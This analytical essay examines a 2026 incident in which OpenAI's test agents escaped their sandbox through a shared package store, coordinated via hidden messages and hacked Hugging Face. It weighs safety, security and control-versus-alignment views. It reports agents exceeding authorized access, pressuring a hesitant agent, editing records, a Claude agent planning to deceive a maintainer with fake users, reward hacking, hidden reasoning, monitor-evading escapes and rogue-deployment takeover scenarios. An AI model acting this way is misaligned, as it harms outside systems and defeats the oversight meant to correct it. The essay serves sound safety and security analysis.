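A more capable agent has more ways to cheat. Its cheating could also be harder to notice if it behaves well only when it recognizes a test. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's view that models already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. When a developer sees less cheating after a round of training, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to behave only when tested. Pachocki adds that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought, which had been its main way of telling these two outcomes apart.

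But more capable models are not necessarily less aligned. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, as "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits OpenAI's long-running research. He also warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting the improvement, but less interest in publicizing the warning. Mowshowitz is not reassured. He puts the model that broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 in the same class as Astra, and finds that break-in more frightening than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have corrected the problem between July and Astra's release, but outsiders cannot easily check.

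### Why a rogue agent is dangerous in itself

The incidents did fairly little damage, but safety researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because the damage depended on what the agents happened to need. Agents that will break into a company for a clue about a test might also break into one for something whose theft would do far more harm.

Safety researchers have long argued that capable systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same kinds of power, because things like computers, passwords and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any purpose. This idea is known as instrumental convergence, and the July attack offers some support for it. When Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents sort the reasoning of 100 attackers, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords, beyond any particular clue. Many attackers' reasoning did not clearly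 explain how Hugging Face would help them, only that something useful might turn up there.

It is also hard to predict where such agents will stop. OpenAI's agents stopped short of manipulating people, but about two weeks later an agent in the British tests tried it. According to Field, Christiano told his audience that a Claude agent had posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub and then "ran into humans as an obstacle". It considered lying to the project's maintainer and using fake users to apply pressure, then created one to argue that the code was reasonable. This appears to be the most serious case that AISI reported, in which the attempts failed. Someone who had read only the July transcripts might have concluded that agents will hack computers but not manipulate people.

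Safety researchers also worry that rogue agents could obstruct the people trying to correct them. Cotra describes one way this might end in disaster, starting with a rogue deployment, meaning agents that run on an AI company's own computers without its knowledge or control. The agents weaken the systems that would detect them. As the company builds more capable models, the agents recruit them and try to shape their aims. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the rogue agents control both the business and the development of its next models. If governments and armies depend on those models by then, the agents could seize power over those institutions too.

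Small parts of this have happened. Agents on a newer model regained control of Artifactory using keys that the July attackers had left behind. Wijk and colleagues also mention that a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and began signing messages as the first group had. But nobody has seen agents try to shape the aims of a future model, which would be much harder than using a key they had found. The later agents also set off an alarm when they took over part of OpenAI's cloud.

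### Passing a test or seeking power

The investigators' findings on motive don't fit well with talk of takeover. Most of the agents were trying to pass a test and gave little thought to deceiving people. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' efforts to get past security as short-sighted, aimed at whatever blocked the next move. One agent had set a trap that would report on the scorer to the other agents after its own run had ended. It removed the trap minutes before submitting its answer because a malfunction might have made it fail, a risk that would presumably have mattered less to an agent seeking takeover.

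Safety researchers reply that a system can do great harm without wanting power. The leading organizer on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's computers ran the programs it was supposed to attack, and it sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it seems to have lost interest. It was willing to help break into the company in case that proved useful, though it apparently had no wish to control Hugging Face. An agent that needed more computing power might treat a hospital the same way.

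The agents were trying to fool a machine, but that is not very reassuring either, because people would later read the same records the agents learned to falsify.

The finding is also less certain than it sounds, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues report that its summary of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change's harmless-sounding label was deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios.

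The reply about power is convincing about accidents but less so about takeover. An agent that will do almost anything to finish a task could cause a disaster without any further ambition, and people constantly give agents tasks. But Cotra's route to takeover requires agents to pursue a common purpose over months and across several generations of models, and most of the July agents had a purpose that ended with their test. The best evidence of a longer-lasting purpose is that the agents passed on their notes and sometimes sacrificed their own chances to help others, though many that made this sacrifice believed they had already failed.

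### How close the danger is

Christiano has given the most specific warning. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he said in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano* that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

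These numbers are judgments that do not depend mainly on the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. A reader who thinks the July agents were badly misaligned but doubts that superintelligence is a year away would arrive at a much lower figure. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

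Shortly after the investigators published their report, Cotra made a separate forecast that agents would probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she also said that the July attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. Before the investigation she had expected a few separate escapes, and she was surprised by the number of agents, their cooperation and their willingness to help one another. "Halfway" was her impression of the size of the jump after reading the transcripts, not a measurement, since nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps would be.

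Pachocki expects further leaps in capability over the next few years, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, though he gives no odds. Mowshowitz, who also sets no date, largely agrees with some critics that everything the agents did was predictable. He takes this as a reason to expect worse, since companies are still training models in broadly the same way.

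Cotra and Mowshowitz both call the attack a warning shot, and Cotra thinks it may be the last clear one. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might try harder, and a company could cover up what it found. Mowshowitz considers it lucky that the July agents attacked an outside company, because otherwise the public might never have heard about the failures inside OpenAI. OpenAI's silence about the wiki supports his view, although outsiders eventually found that case and several others without the company's help.

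## The security practitioners' view: a failure of basic precautions

Many security practitioners blame the July attack on a badly built test. OpenAI took models that were good at breaking into computers, switched off the filters that normally restrain them, and ran them in an environment with a way out. They think a competent security team would have assumed that anything running in the test environment was hostile.

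The security engineer Horatau (2026) argues this in detail in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. Horatau thinks that almost everything OpenAI presents as evidence of its models' ability resulted from both the models and their surroundings. For example, the agents' secret message board was less ingenious than it sounds, because OpenAI had given them a login to the same storage and permission to write there.

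### Rules older than the models

Some of the rules behind this criticism date from the 1970s. One is least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs and so limits what an intruder gains by taking it over. Another is separation of users. Each person or program has its own account and storage, so that one cannot read or alter another's work and defenders can tell who did what.

Defenders also use firewalls to restrict outgoing traffic, because an intruder who is already inside needs outgoing connections to fetch tools and send out stolen data. They log what each account does and set up live alerts so that someone sees suspicious entries while there is still time to act.

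The reference monitor is the idea most directly relevant to alignment. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component outside a program that decides whether to allow each of the program's actions. To deserve trust, it must be tamperproof, check every access, and be small enough for people to verify completely. A language model fails all three conditions. Text it reads can override its instructions, it cannot reliably check its own actions, and nobody can verify billions of parameters the way an auditor can verify a short program.

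The article therefore proposes treating every action a model attempts as a request. A small program outside the model compares the request with the permissions for that task, then allows or refuses it and records the decision. CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, works this way and protects a system even if the model inside remains easy to trick. The article is about businesses that use AI, not about OpenAI's tests, and it accepts that alignment is necessary. But it helps to explain why alignment research does not reassure security engineers, who would welcome a well-behaved model but would still not rely on it to enforce its own limits.

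### What the agents shared

OpenAI had applied some of these rules. Each run had its own container, a walled-off software environment, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately. Horatau calls this a reasonable design. The problem was Artifactory, the package store, which every agent could reach. Many agents used the same login, so Artifactory could not tell them apart. The store was also connected to the internet because it had to fetch packages from there.

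The agents needed to download software, but they could also leave files behind. OpenAI dates the first such file to April 20, almost twelve weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. After the outage in early July, the company removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes it knew about. Agents could still create folders in the rebuilt store without logging in, and they wrote new messages in the folder names.

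One episode supports the practitioners particularly well. On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's limits on outgoing traffic stopped it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which was an exception to those limits.

OpenAI closed the exception after it discovered the attack. It initially denied all outgoing connections from these environments, required a stronger kind of sandbox, and eventually removed Artifactory from them. OpenAI could evidently have taken these measures before July, although they presumably delayed some research that depended on downloading packages.

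The July 19 break-in at OpenAI involved even more ordinary mistakes. The keys left over from the earlier attack were in a part of the store that anyone in the environment could read without a password. Separately, agents escaped from a container by adapting a published attack on a recently disclosed flaw in the underlying Linux operating system. Installing updates promptly is the usual defence against such attacks.

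The same criticism applies to some extent to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, a compromised machine that processed datasets had an account that could read a key to the tool controlling access to Hugging Face's server clusters. Tighter permissions might have kept the damage to a few machines. But Hugging Face had not invited the agents in, and it noticed them and shut them out without knowing whose they were.

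### What nobody was watching

OpenAI can now date many of the agents' actions to the minute, so the records existed, but no system was reading the agents' chains of thought and alerting staff during the attack. OpenAI already had monitors for this purpose but used them mainly on models writing code inside the company and less on research runs. OpenAI wrote in its August report that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face.

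This is a damaging admission, because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The purpose of the test does not excuse the omission either, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm, unlike the hacking filters, would not have lowered any scores.

The claim needs some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack, so they may now recognize it better than they would have at the time. Paging someone also helps only if that person stops the run, and the staff who answered the June 27 alarm let the test continue.

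*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary from the security research firm IANS, gives advice on decisions as well as equipment. It tells companies to define in advance when an agent's odd behaviour becomes an incident, and to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. It also recommends comparing records across runs, since a login that looks harmless in one run may not look harmless when hundreds of agents are using it. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule, under which its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building tools to stop whole classes of tests quickly.

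Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

### The charge of negligence

Jake Williams, one of the experts quoted by IANS, objects most to OpenAI's failure to add enough monitoring to catch agents exploiting Artifactory again after its security team had already seen them do it. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". A colleague, Jessica Hebenstreit, thinks OpenAI's report makes the company look worse by exposing how many controls were missing. She also faults OpenAI for telling other defenders to learn from the attack without explaining what they should do, when it could have paid for a public working group to develop better practices.

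Kapoor and Narayanan report that "ineptitude and negligence" is also the dominant explanation in the technology community outside AI. People there often sound less patient. After reading that thousands of test environments had permission to write to one shared directory, the hedge fund investor Jared Kubin called it "101 stuff".

OpenAI defends its controls as a balance between security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. But Barry (2026) concludes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI was itself running ExploitGym to find out how good its models were at hacking.

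OpenAI also says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. This may excuse the leaders, but it is a poor excuse for the company, because it had the information and no reliable way to get it to the people who needed it.

Some safety researchers agree with much of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that a company building AI has "to be able to contain it". Another expert in the same article thought OpenAI should have found a way to air-gap the test (run it with no connection to outside networks), but acknowledged not knowing the details of the setup. Outsiders now know more, but most of it still comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine the safeguards, and nobody independent has published a full study of them. The case for negligence therefore rests largely on what OpenAI has admitted.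 The company is unlikely to have exaggerated its faults but may have left some out.

Some also suspect that talk of rogue AI suits the companies, since reporting an "unprecedented" attack is less embarrassing than admitting to a shared password. An expert quoted by Live Science points out that the companies have every incentive to show that their models are extraordinarily capable and that the companies take the risks seriously.

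This suspicion can go too far. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that the agents were coordinating with one another as instructed. In this test, though, each agent was supposed to work alone, and many knew that the attack was outside their task. The sandbox's failure is well documented and can be established without denying the agents' misconduct.

### Civilizations and shared folders

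The dispute over language began with a widely read summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described three consecutive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. He said that agents became giddy with excitement and that some died. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". The AI critic Gary Marcus agreed and reprinted most of Seth's complaint (Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*).

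Seth's first objection is that such language distracts people from the lax testing arrangements. It may also lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and it encourages calls for AI rights on the grounds that agents can suffer or die. The first objection is a good one, because a reader who hears that a civilization rose from the ashes of its predecessor will probably not ask who had permission to write to the folder.

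Seth's alternative also has problems. He writes that agents follow their code as water flows down a slope, but no programmer coded these agents to attack Hugging Face. Their tendencies came from training, and the attack went against their instructions. Someone who expected them to behave like ordinary software might well have built the same sandbox that OpenAI did.

It seems more useful to judge each word separately. "Planned" and "asked for help" describe behavior visible in the records and help a defender know what to look for. "Giddy" and "died" add claims about experience that the records cannot support and a defender does not need. "Civilization" is a poor name for messages about training exercises and tests, even if agents kept posting them for weeks and organized themselves remarkably well.

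Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, object to the word "rogue" for a different reason. In their essay for the magazine Noema (Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*), they argue that a truly general intelligence would question a plan that stopped making sense, while language models only extend a story that is already under way. They see the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of the limits of AI's generality.

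This is an argument about the nature of intelligence, and a security engineer could accept or reject it and still take the same precautions. It is also less comforting than the title suggests, because a system that can break into a company but cannot question an absurd plan is close to what many safety researchers fear. Some of the July agents did question their plans. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked password was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of getting a solution. Archer and Suhendra could reply that this was not real reflection, but that would not have made Hugging Face any safer.

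### Unknown flaws and determined intruders

An obvious objection to the practitioners' view is that the agents were not ordinary malicious software. A computer worm follows steps its author wrote, so blocking those steps usually stops it. The agents looked for other routes when they were blocked, and they recruited helpers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real systems without authorization. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board and gave the paused agent a six-minute deadline.

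The agents also found several previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's systems. Installing updates promptly would not have fixed these flaws, because no updates for them existed.

Practitioners answer that they have never planned only for worms, because human intruders make plans, divide up the work and use unknown flaws. Horatau points out that security engineers have been struggling with sandboxes for over 30 years, and that the designers of modern ones, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break out. These designers add further barriers and monitoring to limit what happens next. OpenAI largely accepts this in its own report, writing that the fundamentals "remain as vital as ever" and that defenders should use several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to get an attacker through.

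This reply is convincing for the July attack. The unknown flaws in Artifactory mattered so much because Artifactory connected the test to the internet. A fixed copy of the necessary packages, on a machine with no outside connection, would probably have worked just as well for the test and left the agents much less to exploit.

The precautions may not deserve to be called basic. Most organizations rarely face a skilled and patient intruder, and they do not deliberately give one access. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on its own network, at a speed that human staff could not match. The principles are old, but applying them continuously at that scale is closer to the work of an intelligence agency than an ordinary IT department.

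A weak sandbox also doesn't explain why the agents tried to leave it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander grants that OpenAI may have botched the test environment, but thinks that people who deny this was a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. One of OpenAI's later experiments partly supports both sides. When the company ran the hacking test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, the models' tendency to break into off-limits systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls the result preliminary. If it holds, the company had left out an easy and effective precaution, but one that works by changing what the model tries to do rather than by blocking its access. A safety researcher would therefore want to know how the model behaves when those instructions are missing or when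 it has a strong reason to ignore them.

The practitioners' case is also weaker for the German wiki incident than for the Hugging Face one. The agents in the wiki incident needed the internet for their exercise, so OpenAI could not have cut them off from it, and a ban on writing to websites is harder to enforce than a ban on all connections. Many commercial agents present the same difficulty because customers want them to use websites, passwords and private files.

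## The middle ground: control before alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners about what went wrong in July, and with the safety researchers about how urgently something has to change. They write that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately against its own agents, and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think companies can solve the problem just by adopting 30-year-old security practices, because agents will keep getting more capable, and people will be able to control them only if they invest enough in control.

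Their most disputable claim is that "marginal investments in control" are more likely to be effective than marginal investments in alignment. This claim is about the next researcher hired or the next million dollars spent, given what companies already do. A town with forty doctors and no ambulance should probably buy an ambulance next, even if the doctors save more lives overall. A reader could likewise accept the claim about control and still think alignment is the more important problem.

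### Cheap gains and hard problems

Known methods would have stopped one attack, but this alone does not show that companies should invest in control next. Kapoor and Narayanan add that companies have emphasized control too little even though techniques were available. If so, companies can make large improvements quickly and with little risk of failure. After discovering the attack, OpenAI cut off the outgoing connections and improved its monitoring, which supports this view.

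But these gains end once a company has taken the missing precautions. Any further investment in control has to go into the part that Kapoor and Narayanan call unsolved. The company then has to choose between two hard research problems, control and alignment, and the July attack provides little evidence about which is easier. Their claim is therefore much better supported as advice about adopting existing methods than as advice about research.

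One of their older arguments for control doesn't fit the attack very well. In 2025 they doubted that a model could be trusted to behave well, because it often lacks the facts it needs to tell that an action is harmful. The July agents had the relevant facts and went ahead anyway. This still favours control, but for the simpler reason that a blocked connection works whether or not the agent knows the action is harmful.

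Anthropic's own incidents, separate from the British tests, show how hard it can be to assign blame to one cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

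That sounds like a pure failure of control, and Anthropic at first presented it as one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

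The misinformation given to Claude makes these cases weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, whose participants knew they were out of bounds. But a wrong setting explains only how a model could reach a real system, not whether the model noticed that the system was real or what it did then. Kapoor and Narayanan want lessons from the alignment failure as well as the security failure, and disagree with each camp mainly about what to do next.

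### The three investments

Kapoor and Narayanan call for research into better ways to control increasingly capable agents, work that turns existing research into usable tools, and organizational changes that get companies to use those tools.

There is a clear case for more research on monitoring AI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many of the techniques are new, and that people do not understand well how effective they are or where they fail. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, and flags or blocks actions that look wrong.

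Some people already think this approach is hopeless. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany argued that the July attack showed containment and monitoring are "disproven". Henry replies that the attack didn't test OpenAI's monitoring, which wasn't running on those agents. He also wants researchers to read what a model computes internally, because the July agents were already trying to edit the written record. Apparently nobody did this during the attack. It was impossible afterwards because, OpenAI told the outside investigators, even its own researchers no longer had access to the main model.

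Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may be worth pursuing for the long term, but it is not yet much of a safeguard. Henry himself quotes a December 2025 assessment in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents over long chains of thought, such as the July agents.

The request for new research is also a change of emphasis. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that people would stay in control without technical breakthroughs, partly because a growing share of human work would be controlling AI. The two positions are compatible if steady research is enough, but the later one depends more on researchers, with less certainty that they will succeed.

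Tools are a separate problem from research because an engineer cannot just switch on a published method before starting a test. Someone first has to make it work with the company's systems without using too much computing power or raising too many false alarms.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents gives an idea of what such tools involve. The company first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. They found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad.

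The two stages presumably made the search affordable, since having a leading model read all 481 million transcripts closely would cost too much. But even a capable model can't find incidents in transcripts it isn't given, and one incident stayed hidden for about seven months because its transcripts were missing.

Organizational change is most clearly needed when a company doesn't notice that one of its tools isn't working. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that one of Anthropic's automated filters for chemical and biological risks had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Someone had to be responsible for checking the filter, and more research would probably not have closed the gap sooner.

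The British institute's response to its own incident shows how much time and work a more thorough change takes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened their access to the internet, began monitoring them live and reconsidered their design. Several of its teams worked on this with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute resumed most of its testing at the end of September, about two months after the incident, with some of the work still unfinished. AISI is a public body with no product to release. A company with competitors would find a two-month pause much harder to accept.

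monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a way to check that such changes last. Independent evaluators would work inside an AI company and test its claims about monitoring. They would ask whether monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, whether the monitors would detect a rogue deployment, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, has announced a pilot project with OpenAI. A check on coverage would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's better monitoring did not extend to the agents that needed it most. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise want standards for how AI companies organize themselves, a proposal that depends on who would enforce them.

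### A worked example

A simple calculation makes the choice between control and alignment more precise. It is an illustration and does not come from Kapoor and Narayanan, and its numbers are invented:

expected incidents = runs × share of runs that attempt harm × share of attempts not stopped

Suppose a company runs its agents 1,000,000 times, they attempt something harmful in one of every 1,000 runs, and the company stops 99% of those attempts. Of the 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed. Better alignment reduces the number of attempts, and better control reduces the share that succeed.

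| Case | Attempts | Share stopped | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Half as many attempts | 500 | 99% | 5 |
| Stronger control | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |
| Weaker control | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The comparison favors control because it assumes a larger improvement in control than in alignment. Going from 99% to 99.9% means missing one attempt in 1,000 instead of one in 100, a tenfold improvement, while the alignment case assumes only a twofold improvement. If alignment research also cut attempts tenfold, the result would again be one incident. Equal proportional reductions have the same effect in the formula, so Kapoor and Narayanan's claim depends on whether it is easier to reduce attempts or the share of them that control misses.

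It also depends on whether control gets worse as agents get better. In the last row, the company has changed nothing, but its agents have learned to avoid its safeguards more often, and incidents rise from 10 to 100. To get back to 10, the company would need a model that attempts harm only once in 10,000 runs. Running agents ten times as often would also produce ten times as many incidents if both shares stayed the same.

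The arithmetic treats each attempt as independent, but the July attempts were not. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds followed, so a single hole in the safeguards can let many agents through. But catching one agent can also lead staff to stop all the others, which makes a good alarm more valuable than the arithmetic suggests. OpenAI had a chance to do this on June 27 and let the run continue.

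### Which share is cheaper to reduce

How hard it is to improve control depends on how much of it a company already has. Going from stopping no attempts to stopping 90% cuts incidents tenfold, and so does going from 90% to 99%, but the first improvement is probably much easier. In July nobody was watching the agents' reasoning live, so OpenAI was near the bottom of this scale, where Kapoor and Narayanan's advice is hard to fault.

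Nobody knows what share of runs involve an attempt at harm, and the share varies widely with the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, a safeguard that stopped 99% of attempts would let one through about every 480 runs. But the search of 481 million transcripts found only four serious incidents. Neither figure fits the formula well. The British tests were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off and the internet available. The larger search counted serious incidents, not attempts, and included many runs in which the model had little opportunity to cause one.

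The size of the difference still suggests that companies can influence this share, sometimes with little effort. The best example is OpenAI's later experiment with ExploitGym, in which a commercial product's standing instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into off-limits systems by more than 99%. In the worked example, a reduction that large would leave fewer than 10 attempts, and about one incident in every ten million runs. None of the control improvements in the table does as well.

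This counts against a general rule that control comes first, although the result is preliminary. A standing instruction also does not improve a model's aims. It works only while the model obeys it, and the July agents had ignored an instruction to use only the specified weakness.

Another advantage of control is that a developer can test it by staging an attack. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* describes how to evaluate whether a set of safety measures can control a model that is trying to defeat them. Redwood also found techniques that made a model considerably safer to use without much loss of performance. Measuring the share of runs in which a model attempts harm is harder, because models can often recognize a test.

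The post *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* places less value on experiments of this kind. It compares the two fields at the margin, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that experiments in both fields may be most useful for prompting detailed thought about what would be sensible to do, and that their numerical results matter less. A real rogue agent might differ from the model in the experiment in ways nobody had planned for. For instance, future models might keep learning while they work, which could help them collude.

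This criticism weakens the advantage but does not remove it. A staged attack can at least show that a safeguard fails, and a company that finds the failure can fix it before an agent exploits it. If OpenAI had deliberately tried to get out of its test environment through Artifactory, it might well have succeeded and learned that the environment was not secure.

### Whether monitoring can keep up

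Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investments and policies. The best evidence on this appeared after their essay, and most of it is discouraging.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the British institute AISI's introduction to a May 2026 report, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how people's ability to test, monitor and investigate AI systems might decline. The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

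One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down, since monitoring the chain of thought reveals little about a model that no longer needs one. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

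Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The study does not show how often models leave things out without being told.

The institute also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because this share at least tripled, the number of attempts would have to fall by at least two thirds to keep the number of incidents the same.

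But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. It attempted to escape in the other 36%, and 45% of those attempts succeeded unnoticed, or about 16% of all runs. The sandbox and monitor stopped or detected the other attempts, about 20% of all runs, so the model refused roughly three times as often as those defences caught it. The refusals are some evidence for alignment, though of a limited kind, because a model that declines an explicit instruction to escape might still break out to finish a task, as the July agents did without any such instruction.

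The test was deliberately hard on the defenders. Mythos 5.2 was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor could not read its reasoning. The newest model tested, whose developer the institute did not name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, a lower rate than Mythos 5.2's but higher than the earlier models'. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is encouraging for anyone building sandboxes, because a stronger sandbox forces an agent to do more, which makes it easier to notice.

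The other findings are about how companies train their models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. If that relationship holds, ordinary progress will make chains of thought less informative even if nobody intends it.

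Developers can also do the damage by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

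Google's accident shows why it is misleading to treat alignment and control as separate efforts. An attempt to train better behaviour damaged the monitor's best source of information. Control also depends on alignment because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own models. A company with badly aligned models may therefore have untrustworthy monitors too.

Britain's AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a practical conclusion close to Kapoor and Narayanan's, that overseeing agents while they work is even more important because nobody has solved alignment. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already warned that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to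 oversee it.

These results make investment in control more urgent but less likely to succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism could still prove right, since it was conditional on investments that companies have barely begun. Control also includes restricting what an agent can access, and an agent without access to a password cannot use it, even if it hides its reasoning well. But Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on the share of attempts that companies can stop holding steady or rising, and that share may already be falling.

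### METR's review of Anthropic

An assessment of a whole company, published in October, suggests that neither alignment nor control was the main thing keeping people safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low".

Anthropic's argument combines claims about capability, alignment and control. The company considers its models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they did have such misalignment, which is when control would matter most, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

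Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

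The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, Anthropic had little reason to welcome a finding that its main protection was the weakness of its models.

This protection is unlikely to last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. On METR's largely software tasks, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it roughly tenfold in a year. Deceiving a monitor is a different skill, but it would be surprising if models improved this fast at long software tasks without getting better at deception.

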